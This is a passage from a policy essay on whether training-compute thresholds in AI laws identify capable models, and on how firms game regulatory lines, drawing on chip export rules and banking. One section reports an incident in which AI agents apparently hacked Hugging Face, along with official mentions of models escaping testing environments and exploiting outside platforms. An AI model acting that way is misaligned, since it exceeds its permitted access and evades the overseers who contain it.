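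The exchange rate would still differ between tasks. The same model might gain a lot from extra inference in programming but almost nothing in recalling facts, so it could have several adjusted totals. In mathematics and coding, heavy inference might make even a model trained with 10^22 or 10^23 operations worth examining. By the end of 2024, hundreds of models had exceeded 10^23 operations.

Inference compute is also hard to count toward a threshold because users decide how much to use after the model is trained, whereas the developer knows the training budget before training begins. One customer may ask for a quick reply while another runs the same model for days. If the legal total depended on the heaviest use, a customer could push a model over the threshold long after its release. Adding up everyone's use would soon give a harmless model with a hundred million users an enormous total.

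The developer also isn't always the one running the model. A cloud company can identify a customer who rents thousands of chips for a long training run, but inference arrives as a huge number of small requests, many of them generated by programs. Ansari adds that inspecting those requests intrudes on users' privacy much more than recording a training run does. If people download a model and run it on their own computers, no cloud company has records to inspect.

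A regulator could instead use training compute to decide which models must be evaluated, then require evaluators to give each model as much inference and as many tools as a determined user could afford. The regulator would not need to convert between training and inference compute, but evaluators would have to choose a spending limit, and models below the threshold would still not have to be evaluated. The European guidelines move slightly in this direction by strongly advising providers that contest a model's classification to give any details that affect the model's capabilities, including its expected use of tools.

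### Telling avoidance from ordinary engineering

Companies had good reasons to use all four routes before any law set a compute threshold. A student model with a tenth of its teacher's parameters needs about a tenth of the computation to answer each question, so a company with millions of users would distil its models anyway. Researchers published the work on kickstarting in 2018 and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, in 2019. Using these techniques is therefore no evidence that a developer is trying to escape a rule.

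Better evidence of gaming would be a choice that makes little sense without the threshold. For example, a company might stop training just below 10^25 operations and pass the model to a partner, which finishes training with the same data and staff. The transfer adds nothing to the model's abilities, but under the one-third rule both companies could stay outside the European systemic-risk duties, unless the partner was acting on the first company's behalf. The guidelines suggest looking at who controls the model's weights, which matters when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service.

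Pistillo and Villalobos want to separate legitimate fine-tuning from "disguised model retraining", but their 15 percent rule measures only the amount of fine-tuning. A hospital that retrained a model extensively on medical records could exceed the limit without meaning to evade the law, while a developer determined to avoid the rule could stop at 14 percent. Intent may matter when a regulator decides on a fine, but it doesn't change what the finished model can do, so a regulator trying to find dangerous models needs to examine the hospital's model too.

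## Whether training compute still picks out the most capable models

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California and New York use 10^26 operations as the threshold for identifying models at that frontier. If a leading company can build such models without crossing the threshold, the threshold fails as a first filter, because those models are never examined more closely.

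### What Anthropic disclosed

*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes an essay on pretraining loss by Anthropic co-founder Kaplan. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, and says that total training compute now reflects a model's ability much less well than its loss does. He thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run, even if it did nothing to slow itself down.

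Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Companies use a lot of it on experiments, which don't count toward any model's compute total. A company with more chips can therefore find better methods sooner, which will make its models more capable without necessarily raising their compute totals.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports McCandlish's clarification that the low figures include reinforcement learning and other post-training. That would rule out the explanation that Anthropic counted only pretraining.

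Anthropic did not give totals for individual models, and "most" allows exceptions. Replying to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have taken more than 10^26 operations to train, and probably Opus 5.5 too. His guess for Fable 5 is about 3 × 10^26. Nesov estimates compute from prices and hardware, and the disclosure shows how uncertain that method is. He previously estimated that the Opus 4 models began with a pretraining run of about 3 × 10^26 operations, but now thinks some of them took less than a third of that.

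The disclosure does not establish that Anthropic's best model was trained with relatively little compute. The company's models may still rank roughly in order of training compute, with the strongest above 10^26 and the rest below. Even then, a regulator who looked only at models above 10^26 would miss some that were at the frontier when Anthropic released them.

The ranking also changes quickly as methods improve. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Fable 5 scored 169.9 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 scored 174.6 in August. Opus 5.5 scored 177.4 in September, although Anthropic built it on a smaller pretrained model than the one behind Fable 5.2, which scored 179.4. A smaller model can take more compute if the developer trains it for longer, so Opus 5.5 may not have used less. But the scores suggest that a few months of better methods can outweigh a difference in size.

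The disclosure means that SB 53 would not have required transparency reports for most of the year's Claude models. Europe's threshold of 10^25 may have covered many of them, but it is impossible to tell how many from "under 10^26" alone.

### The Hugging Face incident

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Chinese news report, McCandlish wrote that relying on the American threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face outside regulation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calls it the "OpenAI / Hugging Face hacking incident" and has investigated how the AI agents involved behaved, reasoned and collaborated. It was probably one of the cases behind the Governor of California's announcement of 18 November, which mentions dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities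 on outside platforms.

If McCandlish is right, the model or models involved presumably took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That would be stronger evidence against the threshold than a high benchmark score, because the models had done something a regulator would want to know about. Outsiders can't easily check, because AI companies usually keep their compute totals secret.

Even with a lower threshold, SB 53 might not have covered the incident. As enacted, the law limits reportable incidents mostly to those involving death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so a break-in that hurt nobody could fall outside it whatever the size of the model.

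The experts who advised Newsom in November recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. If the legislature adopted this recommendation, a company's basic safety duties would no longer depend on compute, though compute could still determine which models got the most attention.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

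Models below 10^26 can reach the frontier because the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that it falls about sixfold a year. If g is the yearly factor, the time it takes for the requirement to fall tenfold is

t = ln 10 ÷ ln g

With g = 6, t is 1.29 years, so an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 after about 15 months.

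Other estimates of g vary widely. An earlier study, also led by Anson Ho, put it at about three. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft agreement, estimated 16 to 60 for companies catching up with an existing level of ability. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found that between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or slightly less than twofold a year.

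| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for 10^26 to become 10^25 | Compute needed after two years, starting from 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.9-fold | 44 months | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| Ho's earlier study | 3-fold | 25 months | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 15 months | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Scher, low estimate for catching up | 16-fold | 10 months | 3.9 × 10^23 |
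| Scher, high estimate for catching up | 60-fold | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 |

The studies disagree partly because they defined equal performance differently. Ho's earlier study compared how well models predicted text, which leaves out most of what they gain from reinforcement learning and other post-training. The later study used benchmark scores, which include those gains. Patel and Han also used benchmarks, but relatively easy ones, and tested only publicly available methods and data. A company's private methods might be better.

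Small experiments may also understate the progress that matters for a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations, because some methods help large models much more than small ones. Patel and Han's largest experiments used 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth of the American threshold. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates the effect of scale with invented numbers. A mixture of experts might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary design at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. A company training a frontier model would then save three-quarters of its compute with a method that looked like a minor improvement in small experiments.

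Scher's figures are so high mainly because he looked for the model that had reached each level of ability with the least compute. Most developers are less efficient. Developers who catch up can also learn from published methods, or distil a model that already has the ability, and so avoid much of the first developer's work. These shortcuts are only available once somebody else has built a capable model, so the rate of catching up can't be used to predict how much compute a company will need to reach an entirely new ability.

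A regulator might need both kinds of estimate. The slower rates are better for estimating how long a threshold will keep covering the typical model of a given ability. Scher's rate is more relevant to how soon the first small company or criminal group could reproduce a dangerous model.

An ability that took 10^26 training operations in 2023, when President Biden's order set that threshold, would take 3.7 × 10^24 three years later if the required compute fell by a factor of three each year, and 4.6 × 10^23 if it fell by a factor of six. Both figures are below the European threshold of 10^25. If the aim was to catch models above a particular level of ability, lowering the American threshold to 10^25 would therefore not restore the coverage it had in 2023.

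Patel and Han's finding about data helps explain why an operation count misses so much of this progress. The usual formula multiplies parameters by tokens, and a token of carefully chosen text counts the same as a token of spam. A developer who replaces poor data with better data therefore gets a more capable model without raising the operation count.

### What OpenAI's loss figures add

Algorithms may be improving faster than any of these historical averages suggest. Cotra, Denain and their colleague Tom Cunningham analysed the pretraining losses that OpenAI published for 13 models and fitted two straight lines, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

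Under the scaling laws, a company that increased its compute at a steady rate would see its loss fall more and more slowly. For the loss to fall faster, the company would have to increase its compute unusually quickly, find much better methods or data, or both.

The loss figures alone can't show how much of the fall came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. If larger runs explain most of it, compute could still track capability fairly well, and OpenAI's recent models would be further above the threshold. If better methods explain most of it, a fixed threshold is losing its usefulness faster than the sixfold estimate implies.

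gw (2026) also offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once in a model code-named Spud, with plenty of spare chips to scale up quickly. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud in much the same way. On this account, the steep decline is partly a delayed catch-up that would end once OpenAI had used up its accumulated research.

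Anthropic's losses give a rough check. According to 机器之心, they fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. Between April and November 2026 they fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview to 0.225 for an unreleased model, or about 0.043 a year. Each company's change of pace can be compared, even though the losses themselves aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's rate increased about two and a half times, compared with seven times for OpenAI. That fits gw's view that something particular to OpenAI was involved, though Anthropic's progress sped up as well.

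机器之心 reports that METR put the acceleration in OpenAI's loss at four to ten times but found no comparable acceleration on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Multiplying the sixfold efficiency estimate by seven would therefore be a mistake. The loss figures are a reason to expect the compute requirement to keep falling quickly, perhaps faster than the average from past years, but they don't establish a new rate.

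### Too many models above the threshold

Some capable models fall below a fixed threshold, while more and more models cross it. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models will have exceeded the European threshold and between 45 and 148 will have exceeded the American one (both 90 percent ranges).

To get these numbers, Kumar and Manning projected how much compute developers will use for training each year. They then divided it among models of different sizes as in earlier years, with a few very large runs using much of the compute and many smaller runs sharing the rest. As the total grows, runs across the whole range get larger, so models in the middle eventually cross a threshold that only the largest used to reach.

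In 2025, Epoch AI similarly projected that about 10 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by 2026 and more than 200 would by 2030. It had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025.

Anthropic's disclosure makes the forecasts for 10^26 look somewhat high. Forecasters have had to rely on outside estimates of how much compute was used to train closed models, and Anthropic says those estimates have typically been too high for its models. If the same is true of other companies, fewer models are above 10^26 than the databases list, and growth starts from a lower base. The forecasts for 10^25 are probably less affected, since a frontier model could take several times less compute than estimated and still exceed that threshold.

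Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold, set at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. Their median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, few enough for a regulator to examine properly. But this rule would not solve the problem that Anthropic has revealed. If the largest run took 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 10^26, which would exclude most of the Claude models released in 2026. An inefficient company with a huge budget could even raise the threshold above the compute used by its more capable competitors.

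Whether it is a problem that more and more models exceed a fixed threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. A new model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations in 2028 will probably be more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2024. It may no longer be exceptional, but if the 2024 model was worth examining because of what it could do, the 2028 model is too. In that case, the regulator's problem is having too few staff to examine the models, rather than a badly chosen threshold.

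### The dispute over 10^25 in the United States

Anthropic and David Sacks draw opposite conclusions from the same figures because they want different things from a federal threshold. When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described 10^26 as a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. According to IT之家, McCandlish's reasons are that a 10^26 threshold can miss highly capable models and that progress may speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. He also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is accelerating research.

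Anthropic's proposal to lower the threshold would place some of the burden on Anthropic itself. McCandlish believes that his company trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do, although he can't see their figures. If he is right, more of Anthropic's models fall between 10^25 and 10^26, and a lower threshold would bring more Claude models under the law than models from most other developers. That makes it harder to dismiss the proposal as an attempt to burden rivals, but a large company can also afford compliance more easily than a small one.

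Sacks claims that 10^25 operations is about a hundredth of what leading models use, which would put them at around 10^27. That may be true of some developers' largest models, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than ten times the proposed threshold. His other objection, that the threshold will cover more and more developers, is better supported, given Kumar and Manning's range.

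Even if many models exceed the compute threshold, the law could still cover few companies, because Anthropic's framework also has a financial test. Almost any company that meets that test and trains general-purpose models could afford to cross the compute threshold many times over, so the financial test would mostly decide which companies the law covered. The compute threshold would mainly separate those companies' important models from their minor ones, and 10^25 does that better than 10^26 if frontier models can fall between the two. Sacks would have a stronger case against a law that used 10^25 with no financial test.

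Neither 10^25 nor 10^26 will remain a suitable threshold for long. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls sixfold each year, cutting the threshold tenfold makes up for only about 15 months of progress. If Congress had adopted 10^25 when Anthropic first recommended it, by September 2027 it would have covered only the abilities that 10^26 covered in June 2026.

California faces the same choice sooner, because the first yearly report on the definitions in SB 53 is due on 1 January 2027. It will cover both the compute threshold and the definition of a large developer, according to the California Department of Technology's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. If the compute needed for the same abilities falls sixfold a year, each report would have to recommend cutting the threshold to about a sixth of its previous value to keep covering them, and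 the legislature would have to agree each time.

### What remains of each side's case

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's remark that a model's loss tends to give a lower bound on its capabilities but not an upper bound. Compute is similar. A competent developer that uses 10^27 operations with current methods will almost certainly get a very capable model. But a developer that uses 5 × 10^25 may get one too, so a low total is no longer good evidence that a model is ordinary.

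A compute threshold used as a first filter relies on low training compute being good evidence of limited capability, because nobody evaluates the models that fall below it. Heim and Koessler's case therefore still works for models above the threshold but has become much weaker for those just below it. The practical advantages they listed, such as early notice and outside checking, remain.

It is unsettled whether the leading language models are consistently those trained with the most compute, as Transformer claims. The claim could be true within Anthropic if training the Fable models took more than 10^26 operations. It is doubtful between companies, because a more efficient developer can match a competitor that uses several times as much compute. Transformer's plan to test each model that goes beyond past experience would need to measure ability as well as size, or it would miss new abilities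 that came from better methods.

Hooker was right that the relationship between compute and capability would keep changing and that a fixed threshold would go out of date. Anthropic's disclosure, two years after her essay, is better evidence for this than her comparisons of small and large models, because it shows frontier models falling below a legal threshold.

The disclosure does not support the stronger conclusion that compute has stopped mattering. It also does not directly support her warning about manipulation, since Anthropic attributes its low totals to better algorithms and is asking for a threshold that would cover more of its models. However, companies that would rather not be covered by the law now know they can build a frontier model with fewer than 10^26 operations.

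## What firms do when a regulatory line is known

AI developers could use most of the loopholes described so far, but showing that companies actually do so takes a different kind of evidence. The closest documented case involves the chips used to train AI models. The US government set numerical limits on the chips that companies could sell to China, and the largest manufacturer designed products to fit under them.

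### Nvidia's A800 and H800

The US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required a licence for any chip that reached two limits at once:

- processing performance of 4,800, which is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation
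- a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second between the chip and other chips

A chip reaches the first limit exactly if it performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations or 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The transfer rate matters because a large training run spreads a model over thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results. If the connections are slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting. The bureau's policy was to presume refusal for most licence applications.

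A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so a designer could avoid the rule by keeping a chip below either one. Nvidia's A100 had a processing performance of 4,992 and a transfer rate of exactly 600. Nvidia kept the processing performance, cut the transfer rate and sold the new chip in China as the A800. A distributor's website gave the new rate as 400, Euronews (2022) reported. Nvidia said that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and could not be programmed to exceed the limit, which mattered because the rule also covered chips that could be programmed to reach 600.

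According to Nvidia, the A800 went into production in the third quarter of 2022, so production began at most a few weeks after the rule appeared. The company had some warning, since the government had told it in August that the A100 would need a licence. Nvidia then made the H800, a similar version of its newer H100 chip, also with a transfer rate below 600 (Fortune, 2023).

All of this was legal and very close to gaming as defined earlier. The slower connections made training only slightly harder. The bureau later concluded that some chips outside its limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, after its engineers wrote software to reduce the time the chips spent waiting for data.

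### The 2023 revision and the H20

A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) stopped using the transfer rate. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around that measure. The new rule combined processing performance with performance density, which is processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

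| Data-centre chips | Processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper tier, licence required | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper tier, licence required | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower tier, advance notice for China | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lower tier, advance notice for China | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The bureau added performance density to stop customers from buying a larger number of smaller chips that would be just as powerful together. If a manufacturer divided the A100 into three smaller chips of the same density, each would have a processing performance of 1,664 and still need a licence. If it divided the A100 into four, each would have 1,248 and fall outside both tiers, because none of the tests applies below 1,600. The revision therefore left this workaround possible but made it less convenient, since a customer would have to connect four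 times as many chips.

The next table applies both rules to five Nvidia chips. The A100 and H100 figures follow from Nvidia's published specifications, and the others from widely reported ones.

| Chip | Processing performance | Transfer rate (GB/s) | Performance density | Restricted in 2022? | Restricted in 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
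| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 19 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 19 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the revision. Its processing performance is about 1 percent below the 2,400 threshold for the lower tier, and its density is a little below 3.2. Its transfer rate is back at 900, the same as the H100's, because the revised rule no longer included a limit on it.

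The H20 was only partly a repeat of the A800. It can do only about 15 percent as much arithmetic as an H100, so for training the 2023 rule achieved much of what the bureau wanted. But the chip was still well suited to running finished models, as Verdict (2025) noted, citing Bloomberg. When a model generates text, the chip often spends more time reading parameters from memory than doing arithmetic. The rule didn't limit memory size or speed, and the H20 has more memory than the original H100 and reads it faster.

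The government closed that gap in April 2025. Nvidia (2025) disclosed that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Officials were concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement made a product line designed to comply with the earlier limits "essentially useless" (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia faces $5.5B sales hit from new constraints on H20 chip exports*, 2025). In its results for that quarter, Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales before the requirement took effect and a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

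The government took longer to address the rental of chips abroad. In 2023 the bureau already knew that Chinese companies were using data centres outside China, and it extended the licence requirement to more countries and to foreign companies with Chinese parent companies. But it only asked for comments on how to regulate cloud companies that rent out computing power. Chinese companies that could not buy leading Nvidia chips could still rent time on them until the government issued a rule on such rentals in 2026, described in TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026).

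By then the limits no longer decided every sale. Since January 2026, officials had reviewed case by case any application to sell the H200, whose processing performance is more than three times the upper-tier threshold. Such review gives manufacturers less reason to design chips around a threshold. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the same generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October, but has since stopped shipping them without explaining why.

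The chip rules gave Nvidia a much stronger motive than most AI laws give developers. Nvidia could barely sell a chip over the limit in China, whereas the developer of a model over California's threshold has to file a report. Nvidia could also spread the cost of one redesign over a large number of chips. The case is therefore better evidence of what companies would do under a hard ceiling than under a reporting duty. It also shows how slowly a government can react. The A800's specifications were public in November 2022, but the bureau took until the following October to change the rule, and another year and a half to restrict the H20.

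### French firms with 49 employees

To detect avoidance that companies don't announce, economists compare the number of firms just below a regulatory line with the number just above it. Without the rule, the number of firms should change smoothly with size, so an excess below the line and a shortage above it suggest that some firms are staying small on purpose.

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) applied this method to French labour laws that take effect at 50 employees. A firm of that size must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, appoint a union representative and send the Labour Ministry detailed information about its staff. In 2000, far fewer French manufacturers had 50 employees than 49. American firms showed no bulge just below 50, so it seems unlikely that 50 is simply an awkward size for a business.

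To measure the effect, Garicano and colleagues needed to know how many firms of each size France would have had without the laws. Firm sizes usually follow a power law, in which the number of firms falls by a constant proportion each time size doubles. This forms a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales. Using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007, they measured the bulge below 50 employees, the shortage just above it, and how far the line dropped for larger firms. They found that the laws cost firms as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour would.

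Their model shows why such a small cost can have a visible effect. A firm stays at 49 employees if that earns it more than growing to any larger size n and complying with the laws:

αf(49) − 49w > αf(n) − τwn − F

Here α is the manager's ability, f(n) is the output of n workers before adjusting for ability, w is the wage, τ is the factor by which the laws raise the cost of each worker, and F is any fixed cost. In one illustration, a 1 percent tax and a small fixed cost leave no firms with 50 to 59 employees. With a 2.3 percent tax and no fixed cost, the same formula gives a gap that extends to about 65 employees. In practice, some firms do appear in the gap, partly because the data contain errors and partly because firms cannot change size instantly.

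Garicano and colleagues estimated that the laws cost France 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely, which is much more than the apparent cost of the paperwork. Much of the loss came from unemployment and from productive firms staying too small. They found that firms at the line were unusually productive for their size, as the model predicts, because many of them would have grown larger without the laws.

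### Banks and their assets

Some American banks have similarly stayed below a regulatory threshold. The Community Reinvestment Act encourages banks to lend in poorer neighbourhoods. Banks with more than $250 million in assets used to face a fuller evaluation of their lending under the Act, as well as extra tests of their investments and services. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Strategically Staying Small* (2022) describes research on banks that held their assets just below that figure. Slower growth costs a bank money, so these banks presumably expected the extra regulation to cost more.

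Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, used the same reasoning to estimate the cost of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis. The more a bank gives up to stay below one of the law's asset thresholds, the more expensive the rules above it must be. They found that the costs were substantial, but significantly lower than banks had reported. AI companies may also exaggerate the burden of a compute threshold when they talk to legislators.

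Clustering below a threshold isn't always gaming. A French firm with 49 employees is smaller than one with 60, and a bank that grows more slowly holds fewer assets. An AI developer that trained a weaker model to stay below a threshold would also add to a cluster without gaming the rule. The A800 is better evidence of gaming because the capability Nvidia removed was small compared with what the rule was meant to control.

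### Whether AI developers do the same

A developer planning a training run just over a threshold could trim it with little effect on the model's performance. If a developer planned to use 1.2 × 10^25 operations and stopped at 10^25, the 2020 scaling study described earlier implies that loss would be about 0.9 percent higher (a factor of 1.2^0.05). Cutting a run of 3 × 10^25 to the same level would raise loss by 5.6 percent. Any clustering should therefore come mainly from developers whose runs would have landed slightly above the line.

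But direct evidence that developers do this is lacking. Hooker, and later Pistillo and Villalobos, wrote at length about ways around a compute threshold but named no developer that had used them to escape a law. Most company responses on record are arguments about the rules, such as the industry's request that the European Commission not count synthetic data. Anthropic's models below 10^26 appear to reflect efficiency rather than avoidance.

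Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a provider has used its right to contest the EU's presumption of systemic risk, because the provider sends its arguments to the Commission, not to the public. If it won, the only visible sign might be its model's absence from the list of models with systemic risk. A lack of public disputes is therefore weak evidence that no provider has contested a classification.

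Some models will land just below a threshold by chance, so landing there is not evidence that a developer was avoiding regulation. The developer may have run out of money, chips or good data, or may have wanted a smaller model that would be cheap to run.

### Why clustering would be hard to see

The French researchers had employee counts for a whole country's firms, but there are far fewer large AI models. Suppose developers have trained 40 models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and that the same pattern continues just below 10^25. About four models would fall between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25, and another four between 10^25 and 1.25 × 10^25. If the developers of two models in the upper group cut their training compute to just under 10^25 to avoid the law, six models would fall below the line and two above it.

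Chance alone would put at least six of eight models below the line about 14 percent of the time, so a split of six below and two above is only weak evidence that firms are avoiding it. If 800 models split in the same proportion, with 600 below and 200 above, chance could not plausibly explain the difference.

Most leading companies keep their training compute secret, so outsiders also have to rely on estimates. If an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, a model trained with 9.5 × 10^24 operations could be estimated at anywhere from 4.8 × 10^24 to 1.9 × 10^25. Estimates for a cluster of models just below the 10^25 threshold would be spread over that range, and many would fall above the threshold.

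Regulators have a similar problem because the laws require more information from developers above the threshold than from those below it. A regulator that sees only models above the threshold may notice that few are just above it, but cannot tell whether the models it expected to find there are just below.

### The data that would settle it

The most useful data would be exact compute totals for every model from about 10^24 to 10^26 operations, all counted the same way. Europe could collect some of this without a new law. Annex XI of the AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to document the compute used in training, and the AI Office can ask to see it. Many open-source models below the systemic-risk threshold are exempt, but their developers often publish enough details to calculate the total.

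The regulator would need the chip records as well as the reported totals, because the Commission's 30 percent margin could let a company get under the line by its choice of estimate alone. If the reported figures clustered below 10^25 and the totals calculated from chip records did not, companies would be adjusting their accounting rather than their models.

Researchers could also check whether the law caused a pile-up just below 10^25. If it did, the pile-up should not have existed before the EU proposed that figure, and it should be weaker among developers that don't sell in Europe. A similar pile-up below 3 × 10^25, where none of the laws in force sets a threshold, would suggest another cause, such as the size of a common chip cluster.

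Test results would help researchers distinguish gaming from ordinary trimming, where a developer avoids the law by building a weaker model. Models kept under a threshold by gaming should be unusually capable for their compute, just as the French firms with 49 employees were unusually productive for their size. Better methods can also make a model unusually capable for its compute, so researchers would have to compare each model with others that the same company trained at about the same time.

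With so few models, a company's own plans would probably reveal more than any statistical test. A regulator could compare the compute budget approved before training with the amount used, and ask why a run ended when it did. Runs end early for many reasons, including technical failures and disappointing results. But if a company stopped at 9.8 × 10^24 operations while the model was still improving as planned, and left idle chips it had already paid for, the decision would be hard to explain except by the threshold.

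## Whether several tests together are harder to game than one

A developer that stops training at 9.8 × 10^24 operations escapes a European-style threshold that counts only compute. Adding other measures, such as those Cohere recommended, can make a rule harder or easier to escape, depending on how the law combines them.

### All, any or a weighted sum

Suppose a law uses three measures: training compute, a test of biological knowledge and the developer's revenue. Each is scored from 0 to 100, with a threshold of 50, and one developer scores 70 on all three. Reducing its score to 50 would cost a hypothetical $3 million for compute, $2 million for biology and $50 million for revenue. For each measure, the cost is proportional to the number of points cut.

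| When duties apply | Cheapest way out | Cost of escape |
|---|---|---|
| All three scores are above 50 | Lower biology to 50 | $2 million |
| At least two scores are above 50 | Lower biology and compute to 50 | $5 million |
| Any one score is above 50 | Lower all three to 50 | $55 million |
| A weighted index is above 50 (compute 0.3, biology 0.5, revenue 0.2) | Lower biology to 30 | $4 million |

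If the duties cost $10 million, the developer saves money by gaming every version of the rule except the one in which any single score is enough to trigger them. Adding a fourth measure to the "all" rule never makes escape more expensive, and makes it cheaper if the new measure is easy to lower. The American chip rule of 2022 had this weakness because it covered only chips that reached both of its limits, so Nvidia only had to get its chips below one of them.

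Under an index, the developer starts with the component that gives the largest fall for the money:

cost per index point = cost per point of the component ÷ its weight

That is $0.2 million for biology, $0.5 million for compute and $12.5 million for revenue. If evaluators would notice a biology score below 50, the developer can get only half of the reduction from biology and has to get the rest from compute, which raises the total to $7 million. Protecting the component that is cheapest to game can therefore help more than adding another component.

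The "any" rule is the hardest to game but covers the most models. If three unrelated tests each flagged 20 of every 100 models, at least one test would flag about 49 and all three would flag fewer than one. Real measures overlap, so the gap would be smaller, but an "any" rule would still send regulators many more harmless models than an "all" rule. The $55 million is an upper limit because one change can lower several scores. Shrinking a model, for example, reduces the compute used and may also lower its score on biology tests.

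### What banks do to a thirteen-part index

Banking regulators have tried a weighted index on a large scale. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, scores the largest banks on 13 indicators of how much damage their failure would do. A bank's score on each indicator is roughly its share of world activity, and its total score determines how much extra capital it must hold. Most indicators depend on the bank's accounts on a single day at the end of the year.

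Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, studied 70 banks from 2010 to 2022, comparing those close to a boundary between capital requirements with those further away. The two groups behaved similarly until the requirements began to take effect in 2016. After that, banks close to a boundary cut their over-the-counter derivatives (contracts traded directly between firms) much more sharply at the end of the year. Naylor and colleagues attribute year-end reductions of about €30 trillion in face value, or 5 percent of the world total, to the index.

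Derivatives have a weight of only 6.67 percent in the index, but a bank can reduce them quickly. Suppose a bank has 8 percent of the world's derivatives and a total score of 235 basis points (hundredths of a percent). Cutting its derivatives by a fifth lowers the total by about 10 points, to 225. That is below the boundary at 230, so its extra capital requirement falls from 1.5 to 1 percent of its risk-weighted assets. If the bank has €500 billion of those assets, it would need €2.5 billion less capital, and it could rebuild its derivatives in January.

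Garcia, Lewrick and Secnik estimate in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important* that up to 13 EU banks lowered their requirements this way over six years, and that three of them avoided the list of globally important banks altogether. The numbers are approximate because the researchers had to reconstruct the scores for other times of year from similar balance-sheet figures.

In *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing*, the Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, disputes the evidence. Some year-end reductions do have other causes, and Naylor and colleagues attribute only about half of the fall in derivatives to the index. They are also less sure that it affects repos, a form of short-term borrowing. But their comparison of the same banks before and after the rule is stronger evidence than a year-end dip alone.

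The banking data also provide some support for an "any" rule. Many of these banks face a second capital requirement, based on their domestic importance, and must meet whichever is higher. A bank whose domestic requirement is higher gains nothing by lowering its global score, and Naylor and colleagues found that such banks reduced their derivatives less on average. Garcia and colleagues saw the same pattern in the banks' scores but had too few banks to establish it statistically.

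### How the AI laws combine their tests

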